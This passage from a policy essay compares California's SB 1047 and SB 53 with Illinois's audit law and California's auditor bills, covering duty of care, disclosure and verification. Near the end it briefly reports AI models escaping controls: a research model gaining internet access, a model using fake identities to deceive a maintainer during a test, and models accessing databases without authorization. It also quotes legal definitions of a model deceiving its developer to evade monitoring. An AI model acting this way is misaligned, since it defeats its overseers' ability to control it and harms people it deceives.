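Disclosure can also fail when it is truthful. "Transparency washing" is the pursuit of openness without more substantial change, as when companies publish long reports and officials file them but the models are no safer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* raises a related concern about whether companies' reports under SB 53 will contain meaningful information or gradually become boilerplate.

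Bommasani and colleagues generally favored public reports, along with "a concrete plan of action" for analyzing the disclosures and basing future decisions on them. The plan matters more, because publicity alone may produce only criticism.

However, the group did not supply such a plan. It wrote that information about safety practices would help the government see whether it needed to do more to reduce risks to "acceptable levels". It did not say what level was acceptable or what finding should lead to firmer rules. A government could follow its advice on disclosure for years and learn a good deal without ever having to decide whether to do more.

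The omission is surprising because Bommasani and colleagues had called in 2024 for a blueprint that matched possible developments, such as a specific model ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer welcomed the proposal that fall and argued that people sincerely committed to evidence-based regulation should offer "concrete triggers for action".

Transformer recommended if-then commitments, which state in advance what protections must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer might have to show that determined users could not get that advice from it. Developers would not have to add the protections until a model had the ability, so people who disagreed about whether that would ever happen could still agree on the rule. Setting the rule in advance would also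 save time. Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months if lawmakers started work only after a model became dangerous.

Triggers warrant caution because they would depend on the same immature tests as any other safety rule. Even a well-chosen trigger can be hard to apply. METR's estimates, for example, ranged from well below to well above Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress. Transformer itself thought it was too early to write particular commitments into law, and preferred to require companies to adopt and keep their own.

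A state could avoid some of these problems by having evidence trigger a decision rather than a particular rule. Suppose a law gave an agency 90 days to propose safeguards, or explain publicly why none were necessary, after two independent evaluators found that a model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials could still use their judgment about an unreliable test or an unexpected danger, but they could not respond only by asking for another study. This would fit the group's call for a plan and answer much of the objection about delay.

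California has since adopted a more limited review. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". They noted that the law requires annual reports, beginning in 2027, to help decide whether to update its definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The reports could lead to changes in which companies must disclose information, but they would not oblige the legislature to decide how safe a model must be.

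## How did this differ from the duty of care in SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have partly settled how careful developers must be, a question that a legislature can put off if it only gathers evidence. The 2024 bill would have written a duty of reasonable care into California law and let the state's attorney general enforce it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy neither recommended such a duty nor argued against one.

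Unlike SB 1047, the working group's recommendations did not include a standard of conduct that a court could find a developer had breached. Although Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before when it endorsed the new bill, SB 1047 would also have required a great deal of disclosure, and more verification than the working group recommended.

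### Negligence and reasonable care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to act as carefully as a reasonable person would to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Someone who fails in that duty and injures another person is negligent, and the injured person can sue for compensation. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. In its analysis of an early version of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the general rule in section 1714 of the state's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care".

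The injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused her a real injury. If a supermarket leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon and a customer slips and breaks her wrist, she can show all of this fairly easily. If a criminal poisons a reservoir with a chatbot's help, the injuries would be clear, but the lawyers could argue about whether the chatbot's developer owed the victims a duty of care, whether it failed to meet that duty, and whether the failure caused the injuries.

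Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The test would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so a careful company would run it. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and a careful company could skip it. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why reasonable care is hard to judge for AI, where experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster differ by far more than a factor of ten.

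Courts also consider common practice in an industry, but they don't treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Hand held the tugboats' owner liable because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

### What SB 1047 required

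The duty in SB 1047 was narrower than the general duty of care because it concerned only very large models and very large harms. The final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

A "critical harm" was one of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

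- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

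Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections and tests that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. It also had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it, which would have ruled out much of the vague wording that SaferAI later found in companies' frameworks.

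Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If there was still an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not release or use the model.

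Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. Each year a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance that considered whether the protocol might be inadequate even if everyone followed it. From January 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and provide unredacted documents for the audit. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included theft of model weights and failure of important controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

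No official had to approve a model before its release. The developer wrote its own protocol and made the first judgment about whether the risk was reasonable, so SB 1047 also involved a good deal of trust. If the attorney general sued, a court would make the final judgment. The bill listed four considerations as relevant but not conclusive:

1. the quality of the developer's protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
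3. whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were stricter, requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill's author had switched to "reasonable care" because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog", criticizing the bill's changes in Tech Policy Press.

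### Who could sue, and when

The attorney general could sue a developer for violating the bill, and employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation. The bill gave victims of a disaster no new right to sue, but they kept any rights they already had under other laws, because the bill added to existing duties and did not replace them.

The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost just over $100 million, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

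When a violation had caused no harm or imminent threat, the main remedy was an injunction, a court order requiring someone to do or stop doing something. The attorney general could seek one for any violation of the bill, but Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable".

### Disclosure in both approaches

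Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that SB 1047 had aimed partly at making safety practices more transparent. The table compares the bill with their recommendations.

| | SB 1047 | The 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers must write, follow and publish a protocol, with limited redactions | Developers should disclose more about risks, safeguards and testing |
| Outside checks | A compulsory annual audit, with the auditor's report published in redacted form | Legal protection for outside researchers, but no duty to give them access |
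| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Protection, with lawmakers to decide whom it covers |
| Incidents | Developers report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Developers must report and users may report, with no set deadline |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |

The report called for more openness about where training data comes from and how people use models, which SB 1047 did not address. But the bill was much stricter about verification. An auditor with a legal right to unredacted records can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which a researcher protected by a safe harbor usually cannot do.

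Anthropic's phrase "prescriptive technical mandates" describes only part of SB 1047. The shutdown capability was a technical mandate, and the audits and reporting deadlines were prescriptive. But Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in August that companies could decide the details of their own safety protocols. The duty of care was one of the least prescriptive parts of the bill, because it specified what developers had to prevent but not how.

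### A developer that honestly plans to do almost nothing

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, then publishes a one-page safety plan. Under the plan, it will run one short test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and release the model whatever the result. The developer follows the plan and truthfully publishes the result, which is worrying.

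If the state had adopted only the measures in the report, the company would not have violated them. Outsiders could confirm that it had run the test and described it honestly. Journalists might criticize it, some customers might leave, and lawmakers would learn that they needed a stronger rule. Anthropic had raised this problem in its August 2024 letter, writing that transparency alone could let developers declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

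Under SB 1047 the plan itself would have been a violation, because its protections fell far short of reasonable care. If the test result indicated an unreasonable risk of critical harm, releasing the model would have been a second violation. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. If the release posed an imminent threat, or someone later used the model to cause harm, the company would also have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation.

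The bill would have been weaker against a careless company that got lucky. If the test had found nothing, the attorney general could still have shown the plan was inadequate, but might have struggled to show a threat of irreparable injury. The company might then have carried on without paying a penalty.

Ordinary negligence law applies to the company with or without SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues made the same general point about the internet, that when legislators don't act, courts apply tort, criminal and contract law to new technologies. If a terrorist used the model to make a weapon, the victims could sue, even if the company had been honest in its one-page plan, and could use that plan as evidence that the company had seen the danger and ignored it.

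However, such a lawsuit comes after the disaster. The victims would have to show that the model made a difference, and a court might decide that the terrorist alone was responsible. In a 2024 RAND study of American tort law, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face considerable liability, especially if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. But they found it very uncertain how courts would treat a developer whose model someone else had misused.

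### How a "race to the top" is supposed to work

Bommasani and colleagues expected companies to behave better even without a new legal standard. If every developer's safety measures and risk assessments are public and outsiders have verified them, a company that does less than its competitors will stand out and attract scrutiny, which gives it a reason to catch up. They called this a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety work to keep pace with one another.

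Lawsuits provide a second incentive. A developer that follows verified good practice can cite it in court, which lowers its legal risk, while companies with "suspect safety practices" are the most exposed. The group drew this lesson from the tobacco industry, where secrecy ended in very expensive lawsuits.

The second incentive depends on negligence law, because a record of careful work helps a developer in court only if the court would hold a careless developer liable. The group's approach relies on an existing duty of care without clarifying or strengthening it. If courts decided that developers were not responsible for what criminals do with their models, much of this incentive would disappear.

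The incentive from publicity also depends on three conditions. Outsiders must be able to tell good safety work from bad, and someone who can reward or punish the company, such as a customer, investor or insurer, must care about the difference. The second condition is easier to imagine for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice than for one that might help start a pandemic, because most victims of a pandemic would not be the developer's customers. The reward must also be worth more than the time and money spent on careful testing, plus any business lost to a competitor that skips it.

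Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that sixteen companies had committed to publishing one by May 2024. The early rise in transparency index scores also suggests copying.

The evidence about the frameworks' contents is worse. SaferAI's low grades showed that most companies had not copied the best practices their competitors had already published. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that leading companies were weakening their commitments to pause development, which is closer to a race to the bottom.

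This record is not a fair test of the group's proposal, because most of the disclosure was voluntary and outsiders had verified little of it. A company that voluntarily discloses bad news may look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, and a mandatory rule removes that disadvantage. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53 in 2025, warning that without required transparency, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete. But mandatory disclosure does not ensure that anyone will reward careful developers. Even the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

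SB 1047 would have given the race to the top some legal force. Under the third consideration on its list, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, so each improvement by one company could have made it harder for the others to defend doing less. The weakness of comparison is that the whole industry could become careless together. But the list was not conclusive, so a court could still have found every company's protocol inadequate, as Learned Hand did with the tugboats in The T.J. Hooper.

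### The case for the duty

Supporters of SB 1047 stressed how little it would change. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "reasonable care" is the default standard in common law, so developers would not have to prove that their models were safe or prevent every harm. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes him saying that the bill "codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. Colorado also passed a law with a similar duty in 2024. It requires developers of certain high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

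This argument is right about the standard of care. But SB 1047 would also have required annual audits and let the attorney general sue under a dedicated statute to stop a dangerous release, which ordinary negligence law does not do.

A better argument is that the bill would have settled whether developers have a legal duty to guard against misuse, which is uncertain. In July 2024, when Anthropic was offering to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it, the company argued that developers should share responsibility for misuse. It said courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Without a statute,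 nobody will know whether courts agree until after a catastrophe.

The standard would also have changed as the science advanced. If researchers invented a much better test for biological risk, a developer that ignored it would soon fall short of reasonable care, without any new legislation. Legislators would have had to keep amending a statute that listed the best tests of 2024.

The strongest reason for a duty that the state can enforce early is that compensation works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. In purely financial terms, it would be irrational for the company to spend $50 million on removing the risk, even though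 the public would gain twenty times that much. Lawsuits after the event and loss of reputation cannot fully close this gap, but an injunction can, at least in principle, because it prevents the release. Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, said in Wiener's press release that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth".

### The case against the duty

A court judging a surgeon can ask other surgeons what they would have done, but AI developers have much less settled practice to draw on. In July 2024, Anthropic said that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, yet found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company feared that the state would "simply be wrong" about which measures prevent a catastrophe, and that mistaken requirements would lock the industry into poor practices.

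Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a plan and be honest about it, without the state judging the plan's contents in advance. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. This would have combined disclosure with a duty of care that mostly took effect after harm. It would have kept courts from second-guessing experimental safety work, but it would also have removed most of the bill's power to prevent a catastrophe.

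The final bill adopted some of Anthropic's amendments, and in August the company decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to apply a standard as open-ended as reasonable care. Others opposed the bill outright. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI also preferred federal regulation and complained of an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported.

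Vagueness is a real problem, since a company that cannot tell what the law requires may overspend on precautions or avoid useful work. Companies already face this problem under negligence law in general. SB 1047 might have made the law somewhat more predictable by listing what courts should consider.

Another problem is hindsight, which tends to make a disaster look more predictable than it was. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought it should, while more than half of those told that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent. After an AI disaster, a jury could likewise find a developer negligent even if it had acted sensibly on what it knew. Good records would partly remedy this by letting a court see what the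 tests showed at the time, and SB 1047 would have required developers to keep them.

The strongest objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but it can do neither after publishing the weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the dangers of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. According to Calvin, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations under the bill. The original developer would therefore have had to consider modifications by strangers, which is close to Li's complaint in *Fortune*.

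Calvin replied that the bill followed ordinary tort law and a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. In judging reasonable care, a court would ask what the developer could have done before releasing the weights, and would not require the impossible.

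For a sufficiently dangerous model, though, the only effective precaution may be to keep the weights private. Supporters of the duty would say this is right, because nobody can recall a model that helps people build weapons once its weights are public. Opponents would say that cautious lawyers would have companies keep harmless models private too. That could weaken verification, since, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, researchers can inspect an open-weight model more deeply than a closed one. The two sides disagree about how often a court, or a company afraid of ending up in court, would mistake a useful model for a dangerous one.

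### Compelled speech

Disclosure requirements are more open to First Amendment challenges than a duty of care, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The working group therefore advised lawmakers to ask for factual, uncontroversial information and keep the burden of disclosure reasonable.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show that the risk is serious in the state. Both came while SB 1047 was pending. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that a law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the danger. Part of its reasoning was that the requirement made companies give opinions about potential harm. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court reached a similar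 conclusion about a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

A developer could argue that a rule requiring it to explain how its model might cause a catastrophe also compels it to state an opinion on a controversial subject. The state could reasonably answer that the social media laws dealt with what people may say and read online, whereas an AI safety report describes the hazards of a product, and courts have long accepted many kinds of product warnings. The state's case would be stronger if it asked only which tests a company had run and what they found. But outsiders also need to know why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the part a court is most likely to regard as opinion.

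SB 1047's requirements to publish protocols and audit reports would have faced the same challenge. Its duty of care was safer from it, because the duty regulated developers' conduct rather than their speech. A developer might still have argued that publishing model weights is speech, as programmers have argued with some success about encryption code. If a court had struck down only the bill's publication requirements, the attorney general could still have sued over a dangerous release. After a similar ruling, a state that relied on disclosure alone would have only ordinary negligence law.

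## Have the laws passed since then verified as well as trusted?

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check that they do. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such a check, with annual audits starting in 2028. California has since passed rules for AI auditors, and New York is setting up an office to oversee developers, but neither state requires developers to hire an auditor.

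### What SB 53 leaves to developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and had revenue, including their affiliates', above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must write and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert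 help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators, for example, but it could comply by writing that it uses none. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that developers only had to explain whether and how they managed the risks.

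Developers also choose what to redact from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, although they must justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. They can rewrite their frameworks at any time, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification should make it easier to tell a sensible revision from a retreat, which Stelling and colleagues found difficult when companies gave no reasons.

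### How the law holds developers to their word

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, which was previously a voluntary promise, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The working group had feared that releasing a model in breach of such a framework might be legal, but doing so now breaks California law.

A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

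The state receives most of its information through the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

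Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and their employer may not retaliate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

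The special protections don't cover an engineer on an unrelated team, but California's older, general whistleblower law can protect her. It covers employees who report violations of law, and ignoring a published framework is now a violation.

| What the state or public learns | Who supplies it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The developer | Anyone, using what is public |
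| Critical safety incidents | The developer or a member of the public | OES |
| Risks from internal use | The developer | OES, in confidence |
| Dangers or violations inside the company | Employees | The attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate |

Little of this counts as verification if that means a check by someone who does not rely on the developer's word. OES has to review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a company, question its staff or test its models. The main independent sources of information are employees and the public. The law also omits the safe harbor for outside researchers that the working group recommended.

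Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers.

### What lawmakers cut

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, four years later than those in SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed their removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Because the audits would have started so late, removing them did little to reduce verification in the law's first years, but it left the law with no date for outside checks to begin.

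Lawmakers also:

- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those in which someone came to harm;
- replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries for OES;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations instead.

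Dropping contractors matters because developers hire outsiders to test their models, and a contractor who sees a company ignore her results may know as much about the danger as any employee. The smaller penalty matters less to a company that cares about its reputation. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the fine, so a single fine would cost less than many of the precautions it is meant to enforce.

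Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

### Does SB 53 "lack verification"?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI regulation, made that charge in a paper arguing that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group thought the law was a good first step for California. But it pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expected enforcement only in fairly egregious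 cases.

The paper criticized the law that was supposed to implement the working group's advice. It quoted the group's own statement, by Bommasani and colleagues, that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims".

Supporters interpreted the law more favorably. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies" in other states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the law's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" about risks and safety practices.

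That description fits the attorney general better than OES. Like most criminal law, SB 53 depends on complaints and investigations, and a company that thinks it might be sued has reason to be honest. Developers must also keep unredacted documents for five years, which preserves evidence that a court could examine. But most crimes have a victim who can call the police, whereas if a developer skips a promised safety test and nothing goes wrong, only a few employees may ever know. Americans for Responsible Innovation was therefore right that the law has no routine verification, although it penalizes dishonesty that comes to light.

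The group also had two complaints that compliance audits would not fix. A developer could still honestly promise to do almost nothing. And if a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the company to reduce that risk only if its own framework commits it to doing so.

### What happened in the law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The month before, Anthropic announced its compliance framework and said it would keep its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document that might go beyond the law's requirements. This could leave a company's strongest promises in the document that is harder to enforce. The attorney general might argue that the law covers both documents, because it defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

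Under SB 53, developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and don't have to file them with the state. The law also doesn't require California to keep a list of the companies it covers, so each company at first decides for itself whether the law applies. The working group had warned about this weakness.

An early accusation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk, *Fortune* reported at the time. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehavior, such as deceiving developers, for any model at that risk level, and said the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed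 this model could not do. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The two sides in this dispute had read the same published document, which OpenAI wrote, and disagreed about what it required. The problem was visible without secret records, and an auditor would have faced the same ambiguity. Clearer frameworks would therefore help enforcement as much as better access to records would.

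The ban on misleading statements has limits too. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI was speeding up its research, which METR criticized, matched the company's best estimate. That would help Anthropic show good faith if anyone challenged the statement. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't mention faster AI research, so a court might decide that the statement fell outside the ban. Anthropic chose to let METR see the fuller private report, which the law didn't require.

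### The incidents that developers may not have to report

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. The event may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, even though OpenAI considered it serious enough to pause this work.

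The law recognizes four kinds:

1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

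A model that reached the internet without hurting anyone would have to fall under the fourth category, which requires deception. If the model found a gap in its controls and deceived nobody, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident, however worrying it was. OES might still have learned of it from a summary of internal risks. But reports to OES are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether the company told the office anything.

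Other events of 2026 would be just as hard to fit into the legal definitions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues noted that models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if it threatens to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. When Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities during a British government test, it was deceiving a software maintainer, not Anthropic.

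By limiting several categories of incident to actual injuries, lawmakers gave up much of the early warning that reports could have provided. Near misses are often the most useful incidents to study because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. There is still a case for a narrow definition, and the working group had advised starting with a short list of harms.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

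Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), described the act as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

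The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

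The auditor has a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including the full text of anything the developer published in redacted form. METR had no such legal right at Anthropic. The developer can still make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's disclosure requirements, explain any material failures and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe its methods, list the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The act allows the developer to redact the report even when officials ask for access to it, so the state gets an independent opinion about evidence it may not be able to see.

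As is normal in financial auditing, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Naming the audit staff and publishing their methods should make leniency easier to spot, but only if the developer doesn't redact the details that would reveal it.

The audit also mainly checks compliance, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass. The Illinois law therefore addresses the complaint that nobody checks whether developers keep their commitments, but not that the commitments may be too weak.

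A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours and calls for developers to summarize their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify.

### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, thought AI models needed more oversight as the public learned about AI's potential risks to humanity.

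SB 813, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay an IVO at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

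SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but it offers a modest incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under early versions of the bill, developers could have had their models certified by private organizations approved by the attorney general, and certification would have been a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, and then dropped it. The defense would have given developers a strong incentive to seek verification, but also to choose a lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses from its mistakes.

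They also narrowed what counts as an audit. One version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, included assessments of a model against "an advanced safety standard". In the final text, an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its framework under SB 53 without judging whether the model was safe.

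AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open its register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before accepting a job with the company, but the final law does not.

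An auditor's report must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This disclosure would be valuable if outsiders could read it, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register.

Licensed accounting firms, unlike other auditors, automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they meet their own profession's standards. These firms know a great deal about testing internal controls and conflicts of interest, but much less about whether a biological risk test is any good.

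So California will have a system for deciding who is fit to audit developers, but developers won't have to hire an auditor. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor starting a year before California's register is due to open.

### New York sets up a regulator

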